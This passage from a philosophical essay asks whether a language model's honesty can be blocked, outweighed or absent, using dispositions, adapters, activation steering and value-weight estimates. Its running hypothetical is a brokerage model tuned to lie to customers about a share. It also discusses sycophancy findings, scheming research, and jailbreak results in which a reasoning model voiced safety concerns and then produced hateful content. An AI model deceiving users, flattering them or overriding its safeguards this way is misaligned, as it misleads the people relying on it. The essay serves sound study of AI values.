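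Kittle therefore suggests that an object can't have two opposed dispositions if both are strong and their circumstances are the same or one set falls inside the other. The second condition, about one set falling inside the other, seems too strict. Suppose customers ask the brokerage's model 10,000 sincere questions, 100 of them about the share. It lies in response to 98 of those and answers everything else honestly. The model is honest about 99% of the time overall and dishonest 98% of the time about the share. Both tendencies are strong, and the questions about the share fall inside the wider set, but the model can have both. They conflict only if the narrower set makes up a large part of the wider one. Kittle offers the rule as a sketch, and it could probably be amended to reflect this.

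With the repair, general honesty and a tendency to lie about one share can exist in the same weights, but that doesn't mean the honesty is blocked. Kittle uses the term "masking" only when one disposition causally interferes with the other. We can't tell from the 98 lies whether this happened, because the model might never have begun to give an honest answer.

### Four places for an obstacle

The brokerage could have put the obstacle in the prompt, the model's internal activity, a detachable set of extra weights, or the model's main weights, so it didn't have to fine-tune the whole model.

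The prompt is the easiest case because it lies outside the weights. Even those who deny that an obstacle can be internal can say that the standing instruction to praise the share masks the weights' honesty. However, Handfield and Bird warn that one has to be clear about which object has the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, even when a fail-safe mechanism is ready to drop boron rods into it if radiation rises. But the combination of uranium, rods and fail-safe has no such disposition. In the same way, the weights may be disposed to answer honestly while the brokerage's assistant, which consists of the weights and the standing instruction, is not.

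The brokerage could also leave the prompt alone and subtract a direction from the model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of this technique, in a maze-solving network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and it was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the point where the two paths divided.

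Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with the cheese present and again with it removed, then took the difference. They subtracted this "cheese vector" from the network's activity as it ran. Across 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese where the paths divided. The subtraction left the weights unchanged, and once it stopped, the network would be drawn to the cheese again.

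Mini and colleagues also found that the subtraction often had the same effect as keeping the network from perceiving the cheese, so it may not be a mask. A mouse that can neither see nor smell the cheese still has a taste for it, and nothing is blocking that taste, but nothing has triggered it either. The network's cheese-seeking was masked if the stimulus is cheese in the maze, but merely not triggered if the stimulus is cheese that the network has registered. The same problem arises with a language model. If subtracting a direction makes it lie about the share, the direction may have been involved in honesty or in recognising that the customer was sincere.

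It is also unclear whether the subtraction is inside or outside the model. A separate program carries it out, which suggests that it is outside. But Mini and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to adding a custom bias term, and a bias is a constant that networks normally store with their weights. If the brokerage always subtracts the same direction, it could write the subtraction into the model's file without changing any of the model's answers. Someone who denies that an obstacle can be inside the model would then have to say that saving the file turned a masked value into a missing one.

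### An adapter and its merged twin

The same problem is more serious for the other two places. An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while keeping the original weights frozen. The most common kind is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For example, one of the model's grids of weights, W, might have 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. The adapter consists of two thin grids, B with 4,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,000 columns, which together hold only 64,000 numbers. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W. For an input x, the model computes Wx, the adapter computes BAx, and the model adds the results.

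A developer can also merge the two. Because the adapter's effect is linear, as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) explains, the developer can fold it into the original grid to get a single new one:

*W′ = W + BA*

If each grid were a single number, W might be 3 and BA might be −2. Given an input of 5, the model with the adapter computes 15 and −10 and adds them to get 5. The merged model has one weight, 1, and computes 5 directly. The same holds for full-sized grids and any input, so the two versions give the same answers to every question, apart from rounding.

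Suppose the brokerage's adapter makes an honest model lie about the share. Those who reject inner obstacles can say that the original weights are still honest and that the adapter, which lies outside them, masks their honesty. Once the adapter is merged into the weights, it is no longer outside them, so they have to say that the value is gone. On their view, merging turns a blocked value into a lost one, although no customer could have noticed any difference. Clarke and Ashwell avoid this result because they allow the obstacle to be inside the model both before and after merging. But they still have to explain why the merged model is like the running boy and not like aluminium.

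Fara's distinction between temporary and permanent obstacles doesn't justify the different verdicts, because a company can keep an adapter loaded for years or run merged weights for one afternoon. Choi has a related objection. A brick that kept changing from a block into a ball and back would be a block only temporarily, but while it was a block it still wouldn't be disposed to roll. The copy of the original weights that the brokerage probably has on another disk doesn't help either, because owning a second, honest model doesn't make the first one honest.

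### Looking for an intact basis

A more promising approach is to count a value as present if a separable basis for it remains and can still produce its effects. Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, defends a test of this kind. He imagines a robot whose battery charges its body with enough electricity to kill anyone who touches it. A built-in modulator disconnects the battery as soon as a living thing touches the robot. Once the modulator is removed, the robot is plainly disposed to electrocute people, yet the only change is the modulator's absence. Tugby argues that an absence can't give a thing a causal power, so the robot must have had the disposition all along.

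He draws two conditions from the case, which are jointly sufficient for a disposition with an inner fink. The first is that the object has a part that we would ordinarily take to confer the disposition, and the second is that the interferer can be removed without adding anything to the object. Aluminium fails because the only way to stop it forming its oxide skin is to turn it into another material. An ordinary brick also fails the test for being disposed to roll, because it doesn't already have a spherical part, even though one could chisel a ball out of it.

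An adapter seems to pass this test, because unloading it adds nothing and the original weights are what made the model honest. The merged model looks more like the brick. Its weight of 1 could be 3 minus 2 or 4 minus 3, and the number alone doesn't show which. Someone who kept a record of the adapter could subtract it and recover the original model. But any dishonest model, even one that has never been honest, differs from an honest model of the same design by some grid of numbers that one could subtract. If being able to subtract such a grid were enough to make a value blocked, no model would be missing any value.

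So the test does give a reason to treat the adapter and the merged weights differently. But it's a weak one if the value is supposed to explain what the model does, because they differ in how the numbers are stored and multiplied, while each layer passes the same results to the next.

It seems better to look for the basis in those results. If the brokerage's model still starts towards an honest answer about the share, through the same steps that produce its honest answers about everything else, and a later step diverts it, then both versions have an intact basis and an identifiable obstacle. If those steps no longer begin when the question is about the share, then neither version has the value for such questions, even if the company can get it back by unloading the adapter. Finding that the model represents the share as worthless isn't enough to show that the basis is intact, because the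 same would be true of a competent liar. We would need experiments to find out how often fine-tuning leaves such a basis in place.

Finding a part of the model that blocks a value could be laborious, judging by the maze network. Mini and colleagues identified eleven channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, that tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels clearly mattered, but editing them redirected the network less effectively than moving the cheese did, so other parts of the network were probably tracking it as well. If the tendency to seek cheese can be spread over that many places in a network with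 a few million weights, honesty in a large language model is unlikely to be located in a single place.

The approach must also justify letting one part of a system settle what the whole system is disposed to do, which Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. For example, someone might say that a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can add any two numbers because its processor can, and the display and memory merely get in the way. They would need to explain why the processor should be considered alone and not together with the memory. Adding long numbers requires memory, so the memory is part of the ability it supposedly blocks.

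For models, the problem applies to dishonesty as well as honesty. Suppose the developer had originally made the model honest by adding an adapter to a pretrained network that would play a dishonest character as readily as an honest one. Removing that adapter would restore the readiness to be dishonest without adding anything. The honest model therefore has a blocked readiness to be dishonest, by the same test that showed blocked honesty in the brokerage's model. One can accept this, much as Tugby accepts that a flying bird is disposed to fall, since it has to work constantly to stay up. But then learning that a model still has the basis for honesty is less reassuring, because it may also have the basis for dishonesty.

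The last, practical problem with this approach is that a model could have the value of honesty and never act on it, if the obstacle never goes away. Its answers about the share would then be the same as those of a model with no honesty left, and a customer or regulator who could only ask questions could not tell the two models apart.

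## Is a value that loses to another one blocked, outweighed or merely weak?

A value can fail because it loses to another value, even if nobody has installed an obstacle to it. The familiar human case is weakness of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment about which option is better overall. Suppose a man judges that he ought to tell his friend her novel isn't ready for a publisher. She looks at him hopefully, and he tells her it's wonderful. Perhaps his concern for her feelings outweighed his honesty, or perhaps his honesty stopped influencing him before the two could be weighed. If he does this with every friend and every novel, he may never have cared much about honesty.

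### Knowing as a drunk man knows

Socrates thought that weakness of will was impossible, because people act against what is best only through ignorance. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle replies that this contradicts the observed facts, but he concedes a good deal to Socrates. On his account, the weak-willed man knows that he shouldn't act as he does, but only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk knows things. Passion alters his body, and while it lasts he can't use what he knows. Even if he says at the time that he shouldn't be doing it, that proves nothing, since a drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles, and a beginner can string together the phrases of a science he doesn't yet understand.

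Aristotle also identifies which piece of knowledge fails. Acting on a rule takes a general opinion, such as that dry food is good for everyone, and a particular one, that this food is dry. The weak-willed man still has the general opinion, but he lacks the particular one or isn't using it. Similarly, the novelist's friend might still believe that one shouldn't flatter people but not notice that "wonderful" is flattery.

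Aristotle's remarks about curing weakness of will also make it look like a blocked value. He compares vice to dropsy, which is permanent, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes and goes. The weak-willed man is likely to repent, and he regains his knowledge without new teaching, as a drunk man does when he sobers up. More argument wouldn't have helped him, because he was already persuaded that he should act differently.

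Some of his cases fit less well. He distinguishes impetuous people, who act before they have deliberated, from weak people, who deliberate and then don't stand by their conclusion. The weak person's judgment sounds more like one that was outweighed.

Good conduct reveals little about the dispositions behind it. Aristotle's temperate man and self-controlled man both act rightly, but the self-controlled man has to resist bad appetites and the temperate man has none. Similarly, two models might both tell a user that his novel isn't ready, though one has no tendency to flatter and the other has a strong tendency that its honesty only just beats. Their answers don't show this difference, but the second model is more likely to give way if the user becomes upset.

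### Could she have resisted?

*Rational Capacities* (Michael Smith, 2004) starts from an example that Gary Watson used in 1977 to raise a doubt about weakness of will. A woman has another drink, although it will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. If she is reckless, she thinks the drink is worth it. If she is weak, she judges that she should stop but drinks anyway. If she is compulsive, she makes the same judgment but has an irresistible desire to drink.

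Watson was sceptical of the obvious way to separate the weak woman from the compulsive one, which is to say that only the weak woman could have resisted. Hieronymi (2007) explains in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* that it is equally natural to think the weak woman couldn't have resisted either, given how weak her will was. Smith's later essay, *Gary Watson*, sets out the problem more fully. If the weak woman was able to resist, something should explain why she didn't. She hadn't changed her mind, and by hypothesis she wasn't incapable, so it is hard to see what the explanation could be.

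Watson's own solution compares the drinker with other people. She is weak-willed if someone with normal self-control would resist her desire to drink, and compulsive if even that person would give in. This works reasonably well for drinkers, but there is no settled standard of normal self-control for language models.

Watson's doubt applies to models in an especially simple form. A model with the same weights and prompt does the same computation every time, apart from the random choice among possible next words. If it flattered a user, rerunning the same conversation won't show that it had an unused ability to be honest. Any claim that it could have been honest has to be about other conversations, and whoever makes that claim has to say which ones count.

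### Many near misses instead of one

Smith approaches this question with two versions of an example. In both, someone asks John a question during a philosophical argument, and he can't think of the answer. The John whom Smith calls Ignorant John finds it that night by reading some papers. The other, Blanking John, thinks of it on the drive home and says to himself, "Oh dear! Of course!" It seems that only Blanking John could have answered at the time.

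A single truth of the form "he would have got it right if..." doesn't establish that John had the capacity to get it right. Nor does it help to compare how much would have to change for Blanking John and Ignorant John to get it right. If Blanking John blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain, removing the scientist could be a bigger change than curing Ignorant John's ignorance. Considering only their brains doesn't help either, because a tiny change in Ignorant John's brain might have given him the answer in a freak flash that he couldn't account for, as happens to Smith's Fluky John.

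Smith concludes that a capacity shows itself in "whole rafts of possibilities". Blanking John would have succeeded if the question had been worded differently, asked a little later, or changed slightly in content, while Ignorant John and Fluky John would have failed systematically. Smith adds that a common underlying structure has to explain the successes. If a separate part of John's brain produced the answer to each exact wording, he wouldn't have the capacity.

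An evaluator could apply this by taking a question on which a model flattered someone and writing 200 variants of it. If the model answers 190 honestly, it resembles Blanking John, and if it answers four honestly, it resembles Ignorant John. This is close to Manley and Wasserman's method of counting cases, but because a common structure is also required, she would have to rule out that the model had memorised honest answers to those variants.

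Smith discusses a reckless drinker whose mistaken belief about the value of another drink might be due to self-hatred. He first sets her emotions aside and asks whether she would form the right belief on similar evidence, then asks again with the emotions included. If including them makes her go wrong, the self-hatred explains her mistake. The evaluator can test a model the same way, by asking it the same 200 questions once without pleading from the user and once with it. If the number of honest answers falls from 190 to 20, the pleading matters, but the evaluator can't tell from this whether it outweighed the model's honesty or shut it off.

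Smith thinks Watson was wrong to demand a further psychological explanation of why someone with a capacity failed to use it. On Smith's view, a person sometimes just blanks, and only brain science could explain it further. Researchers can partly do the equivalent for a language model by inspecting and changing its internal activity, so an evaluator has less excuse for accepting that the model just blanked.

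### Objections to Smith

Hieronymi finds Smith's account of the Johns convincing but doesn't think it supports Smith's view of blame. Suppose someone has a heart attack. In many similar situations they wouldn't have had one, and the structure of their cardiovascular system may explain why. They had the capacity, in Smith's sense, not to have the heart attack, but that doesn't show that it was up to them. This objection matters less for models, because a developer can diagnose a failure without blaming anyone.

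She also argues that an offensive belief should matter less in our dealings with a person if it was only a slip than if it is stable. The same applies to models, but the number of questions they answer also matters. A model that fails on one question in 200 has a mostly reliable value, but it would still fail about 5,000 times over a million such questions.

Another difficulty is that, according to *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, Smith's account assumes that something within a person can interfere with a disposition she has. Anyone who agrees with Choi that this is impossible needs a different account of Blanking John.

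Cohen and Handfield argue in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* that doing the right thing isn't always an exercise of the capacity to do it. They imagine a man who has learned to recite pi to 167 decimal places. At a tournament, a nervous benefactor takes over his vocal cords by remote control, and the right digits come out, but not because of his own efforts. Similarly, a model that tells the truth only because the truth happens to please the user hasn't acted on a value of honesty.

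They also think Smith's list of capacities is too short. It includes judging what is best and deciding accordingly, and they add *resolve*, the capacity to keep to a decision. In their main example, a woman decides, against her better judgment, to have an operation, then backs out because she fears the pain. She ends up doing what she had judged best, but they think she was weak-willed both in deciding and in backing out. For models, this suggests testing more than the first answer. A model that says the novel isn't ready and retreats after the third complaint has failed differently from one that praises it immediately.

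A more basic disagreement is whether control separates weakness from compulsion. *Weakness and compulsion*, a reply to Watson, defends the common-sense view that compulsive agents can't control their actions through choice. Gorman, in *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, looks instead at where the desire comes from. For Gorman, a student who goes to a party after deciding to study is weak-willed if, on reflection, she would give some weight to going. Someone acts compulsively if she acts on a desire only to get rid of it.

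Gorman's test helps here because it applies to whatever wins the conflict as well as to the value that loses. If a model gives weight to users' feelings across many kinds of conversation, and flatters the novelist for that reason, its honesty lost to another of its values. But if a researcher's steering makes the model produce compliments no matter what the user wants, there is no rival value, and "outweighed" is probably the wrong word.

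### When the judgment is the mistake

When someone's judgment and action conflict, the judgment can be wrong. Aristotle gives an example from a play by Sophocles. Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus doesn't go through with it because it pains him to lie. Although he abandons his resolution, Aristotle doesn't count this as weakness of will.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) discusses a similar conflict in belief. An AI agent correctly concludes that some software has a security hole. A reliable evaluator then warns it that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but continues to believe it.

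Agolli uses invented numbers to show that this can be the better policy. Of 1,000 conclusions that drew such a warning, 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a good one earns a point and keeping a bad one loses a point. Dropping them all scores 0, and keeping them all scores −800. But suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the good conclusions and 45 of the bad ones, though it can't consult the signal when judging whether a conclusion is justified. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. No study has shown that a current model works like this. A different agent might keep a rejected conclusion because it had overlooked a real mistake, and the two conflicts would look alike from outside.

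Agolli adds that rewarding an agent for agreement between its conclusions and its assessments could teach it to approve whatever it keeps. Training a model to be consistent in its values carries a similar risk. Suppose a model says it should follow an operator's order to mislead customers, but then tells a customer the truth. If a developer resolved the inconsistency by training the model to do what it said it should, they would be training away its honesty.

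### Wants that compete

In many conflicts neither side is mistaken, as in Ashwell's example of a woman who wants both coffee and sleep. Philosophers of mind usually assume that a person's mental states determine her behavioural dispositions only when taken together, so her desires can conflict but her dispositions can't. Ashwell rejects this assumption in *Conflicts of Desire*, where she treats dispositions as the basic properties from which a mind is built.

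If she is right, a model that flatters the novelist may be disposed both to answer honestly and to please him, and the second disposition may mask the first. Whether this makes every outweighed value a blocked one depends on what counts as the manifestation. If it is an honest *answer*, the model's tendency to please stopped it from occurring. But a value is a tendency to *weigh* a consideration, so an outweighed value, unlike a blocked one, has manifested even though the answer was false.

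An outweighed value still affects the outcome, just as the weaker of two people pulling against each other on a rope still slows it down. If the weaker person's hands are tied, his strength makes no difference, and the same is true of a blocked value.

### An illustration with weights and gates

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Each value has a *weight*, which is how much it counts. (A language model's stored numbers go by the same name but are something else.) Each value also has a *gate*, which is 1 if it is open and 0 if it is shut. The *stake* is how much an option does for that value in the situation. An option's score is a sum over the values:

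*score = sum of (gate × weight × stake)*

The model chooses the option with the highest score.

Suppose honesty has a weight of 2 and pleasing the user has a weight of 3. A user asks whether his novel is ready for a publisher, and it isn't. An honest answer would serve only the first value, and flattery only the second. The gate for pleasing the user is open and the stake is 1, so flattery always scores 3.

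| Honesty's weight | Honesty's gate | Honesty's stake | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | flatters |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | honest |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | flatters |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3 | flatters |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 3 | flatters |

At equal stakes the model flatters him. If he mentions that he is about to leave his job and live on the advance, the honesty stake doubles and honesty wins 4 to 3, which shows that the value was present before but outweighed. If the gate is shut, no stake is high enough to produce an honest answer, but opening the gate restores it at a stake of 2. If honesty has a weight of 0, changing the stake or the gate has no effect, and the model will answer honestly only after training gives honesty some weight.

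A merely weak value has a small weight. At a weight of 0.05, honesty outweighs flattery only when the stake is more than 60. An evaluator who never raises the stake above 20 would see flattery every time and might conclude that honesty was missing. No sharp line separates a weak value from one that is often outweighed, since how often a value wins depends on the usual stakes.

The same arithmetic distinguishes Aristotle's continent man, who resists contrary desires, from his temperate man, who has none. Suppose honesty has a weight of 4 in two models, while pleasing the user has a weight of 3 in one and 0 in the other. Both models are honest when the stakes are equal. If pleasing the user becomes twice as important, its weight in the first model rises to 6 and that model flatters the user, while the second stays honest because doubling 0 changes nothing.

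Raising the stakes is a less reliable test in practice than in the table. The man about to leave his job needs the truth more, but it will also hurt him more. If both stakes double, the scores are 4 and 6 and the model still flatters him, even though its honesty is only outweighed. A gate might also open when the stakes are high enough, for example if an operator told the model to stay in character except in an emergency. The honest answer would then return at high stakes even though honesty had been blocked.

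### Estimating the weights in real models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated weights of roughly this kind in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*. They used an experiment and a mathematical model that Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to study politeness in people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model is told the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses the speaker's reply from eight remarks, which use four descriptive words and their negations. People who want to be both truthful and kind tend to call a one-star cake something like "not amazing".

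The mathematical model gives each remark a total utility:

*U = w_inf × U_inf + w_soc × U_soc + w_pre × U_pre*

U_inf measures how well the remark lets the listener work out the true rating. U_soc measures how high a rating the remark leads the listener to expect. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A separate number, φ, represents that balance and ranges from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). The probability of choosing a remark is proportional to exp(αU), so a speaker with a larger α chooses the best remark more consistently. Murthy and colleagues then inferred the weights that would make a language model's observed choices likely.

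The same choice rule, applied to the novel with α = 1, gives an honest answer about 27% of the time when the stakes are equal and 73% when the honesty stake doubles. With the gate shut, it gives one about 5% of the time regardless of the honesty stake. A few honest answers therefore don't show that a gate is open. Better evidence would be honest answers becoming more common as the honesty stake rises.

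Murthy and colleagues tested Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models that were several generations old by late 2026. When the models had no instructions about goals, a small reasoning budget raised φ by about 0.23 compared with no reasoning, and a medium budget raised it by about 0.21. They also told models to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both. These instructions moved the estimates in the expected directions, but much further than the same goals move people. When told to make someone feel good, all three model families put a lot of weight on projecting kindness and little on being informative or actually kind. Murthy and colleagues consider this a sign of sycophancy, though they haven't yet checked it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

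They also followed two small open models through further training, using two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the method. The differences between the two models persisted to the end, which is some evidence that part of what they measured is lasting.

The effect of the instructions suggests that another part depends on context. An instruction doesn't retrain a model, so the model keeps everything it learned in training even when the estimated weight on information falls. But the estimates can't show whether the instruction reduced a weight or partly closed a gate, because choices depend only on the product of the two. A weight of 2 behind a half-open gate has the same effect as a weight of 1 behind an open one. If weights can change freely with context,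 we could even drop the gates and say that honesty has a weight of 0 whenever the model plays a swindler. Choices alone therefore don't resolve the earlier dispute about whether a value is blocked or has an exception.

The method has other limits. Murthy and colleagues point out that the goals that explain human politeness may not best describe language models, and that fitting such a complicated model can give unstable estimates. The data are also multiple-choice answers about imaginary cakes, and a language model might correctly predict what a polite speaker would say without being disposed to say it to a user.

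A weight near 0 on information could thus mean that the model has no such value, has a very weak one, or has one that the prompt is blocking. An evaluator could narrow this down by repeating the experiment without the suspect instruction, and again with more at stake, for example with the baker about to enter the cake in a competition. If the estimate stayed near 0 throughout, she would still have to decide how far to raise the stakes.

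## Do trained language models have standing values at all?

Asking whether a model's honesty is blocked assumes that a model can have such a value. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, mostly because they disagree about what a standing belief, desire or value requires. The least demanding views require only the right pattern of behaviour, while the most demanding also require that the model have something of its own at stake, a past that shapes it, and a lasting representation of itself.

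### When the right pattern of behaviour is enough

Dispositionalists hold that wanting something is a matter of having suitable dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) survey several versions of this view in *AI Wellbeing*. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be inclined to act in ways that would usually help achieve it if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a thing has a desire if attributing the desire to it makes good sense of what it says and does. Neither view requires any particular inner structure, so both allow that machines could have desires.

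Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to *language agents*, not to bare language models. A language agent is a program that gives a language model a memory and gets it to make plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants each have a file of English sentences recording what they have seen and what they want. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Without referring to the goal, it would be hard to say what those conversations had in common.

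"Blocked" has an unusually clear meaning for an agent like this. The agents use the language model to select which memories matter for their plans. If the sentence about the party weren't selected, the agent would still have the goal on file but wouldn't act on it until the sentence was selected again. The desire belongs to the agent, meaning the language model together with its files. The language model alone has no desire for the party and would plan a different event just as readily.

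Nobody can point to a sentence like that in a model without files. A dispositionalist can still call the model honest if it would answer truthfully in enough actual and possible circumstances. These include circumstances in which someone has removed an obstacle, so a dispositionalist can also say that the model's honesty is blocked. An interpretationist can say the same if "honest, but something is in the way" makes better sense of the model's whole record than "honest about only some things". But on both views, if two models would behave alike in every possible circumstance, either both have the value or neither does.

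Some dispositionalists think beliefs and desires require more than dispositions to behave in certain ways. Schwitzgebel holds that a belief also disposes someone to have certain conscious experiences, so a model without conscious experiences could be at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure. They add that we could plausibly know that members of an advanced alien species had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. Whether a model has a value, as defined earlier, doesn't depend on who is right.

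A more serious problem is that a disposition can be too mechanical to count as caring about anything. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to do something from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it arrived at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals rather than by rote. By that standard, a model that says "I could be wrong" only when the user might otherwise rely on a guess has something closer to a value than a model that ends every answer that way out of habit.

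### The trouble with reading minds into behaviour

Interpretationism may also be too generous, since one can describe a thermometer as wanting to report the temperature. Dennett answers that such a description counts only if it explains the thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. This test relies heavily on the observer's judgment, and people credit things with wants too easily.

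*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and this became famous as evidence of her linguistic ability. Then Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

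Summerfield and colleagues see the same risk in research on whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals people don't want them to have. They want researchers to state a more mundane explanation and rule it out. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, and the model wavers between them. Nobody would be alarmed by this, but some experiments in which a model wavers between finishing its task and letting itself be shut down have the same form.

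The warning applies to good values as much as to bad ones. Someone might claim that a model has an underlying honesty that its role as a swindler is blocking. A more mundane explanation is that the model follows whatever instructions it gets. Honest answers to a user who asked for honesty fit both explanations, so honest answers that nobody asked for, or that an instruction discouraged, are better evidence of a value.

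### Shallow dispositions

Even if behaviour is enough for having a value, training may not have produced the right behaviour. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that it hasn't. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but on his account this mainly reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of prompt. A model that has learned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions will usually refuse to help with missiles too, but it may still comply when a prompt makes its norms conflict.

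In one of Millière's examples, a student preparing for a debating tournament asks for hateful arguments to practise against. Being helpful here seems to conflict with being harmless. Millière thinks an ordinary language model has no process for settling the conflict, so it follows whichever disposition the wording of the request activates most strongly.

People face such conflicts too. Millière uses W. D. Ross's distinction between a *prima facie* duty, which carries some weight, and what one ought to do all things considered. For example, someone may have a duty to keep a promise and a stronger duty to prevent a serious accident. Millière says that resolving such a conflict requires noticing it, judging how much each norm matters in the case at hand, reaching a principled decision and acting on it.

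Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to do some of this. But when Millière gave the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 prompts of this kind, it sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then produced the harmful content anyway. In another test, it wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't produce a hateful tirade against philosophers, then produced one while assessing whether each sentence was acceptable.

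Millière considers *deliberative alignment* more promising. This OpenAI method trains models to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI's o1 was trained this way, but in one benchmark it still failed to resist 28% of attacks that used the most effective techniques. Both models date from around the beginning of 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

One objection is that people fall for similar tricks. An office worker might, for example, give a password to someone posing as a colleague. Millière replies that this mostly happens when something, such as time pressure, keeps people from deliberating. His reply implies a difference between a blocked capacity and a missing one. The office worker could have thought it over if she hadn't been rushed, but on Millière's account the model never had that capacity.

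He doesn't show, though, that following the strongest disposition differs from weighing considerations. The model in the earlier illustration with weights and gates also just chose the option with the highest score. Whether a model is weighing considerations depends on which changes affect the score. It is giving weight to honesty, however crudely, if it becomes more honest as the user has more to lose, but not if its honesty varies with changes in wording that affect nobody's interests.

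Millière's attacks show that wording can have this effect. But attackers choose prompts because they work, so the attacks aren't evidence of how the same models handle ordinary conflicts. They also don't show whether a disposition such as harmlessness was outweighed or blocked. R1's remarks about safety could mean that harmlessness still had some influence, or they could be phrases that were never connected to a disposition to refuse.

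### Values that depend on context

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, mainly to explain human values. In this theory, dependence on context is part of what a value is. They describe a value as made up of "shards", which are influences on decisions that past reinforcement has built up and that certain contexts activate. For example, a toddler who has often been rewarded with the taste of juice acquires a tendency to go after juice, and this tendency is strongest when juice is in sight.

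The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied fits this picture, because the maze's layout affected whether the network headed for the cheese or the corner. It would be hard to say which was the network's real goal, and shard theory doesn't require an answer.

On this view, a model that is careful with the truth when it talks to patients and careless when it writes fiction may have a working shard of honesty that fiction doesn't activate. That shard isn't blocked, because a shard is blocked only if the context that normally activates it has occurred and something still keeps it from influencing the decision.

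The normal context is hard to define. If we can define it as narrowly as we like, we can explain any failure by saying that the context wasn't right, and no failure can count against the theory. The same problem arose when the list of exceptions to a model's honesty kept growing. Shard theory offers a way out because it ties each shard to a history of reinforcement. A researcher could use the training record to predict which contexts should activate a shard, then test the prediction on new ones. This would work less well for whatever a language model learned about honesty in pretraining, when it was predicting text and wasn't being rewarded for honesty.

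### Does a value need an owner with a past?

A shard doesn't have to belong to anyone in particular, which would make it less than a value for Zare (2026, *Functional Emotion Without Character*). Zare accepts that language models contain representations of emotions and that these influence their behavior. But she argues that current models lack three things required for character, in Aristotle's sense of a stable organization of dispositions.

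- *Stakes of its own.* Something inside the system has to matter to its continued functioning and affect what it does, as the charge in a robot's battery might.
- *Continuity over time.* Past events have to change how the system evaluates new ones. A log that it can look things up in isn't enough.
- *An integrated self-model.* The system needs a lasting organization that ties its history to its commitments. A description of a persona, which the next prompt can replace, doesn't provide this.

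Zare's standard for values in particular is that they should influence how an agent perceives, plans and acts even when the surface details change, and should persist when nobody is there to approve.

Zare argues that the sentence "your battery is low" would not guide a model's planning as well as an actual low battery. The model can ignore the sentence, or a later sentence can contradict it, but the model can't ignore a flat battery. She allows that text could play the same role if it limited what the system can do next. An agent with a fixed number of tool calls that actually run out would come close to this.

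Continuity is less clearly necessary for having a value. A nurse who couldn't form new memories after a brain injury would meet her patients as strangers every morning, but she could still be as gentle with them as she was the day before. Surely she would value kindness. Zare could answer that the nurse's kindness has a history from before the injury, but a model's tendencies also have a history, since training formed them. Zare also concedes that she has argued that her three conditions are necessary but hasn't demonstrated it.

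If she is right, current models have no character that could be blocked, and honesty as a virtue is missing from them. They could still have simpler dispositions that are blocked, and one of the tests she proposes is to disturb a model's internal activity temporarily and see whether it recovers.

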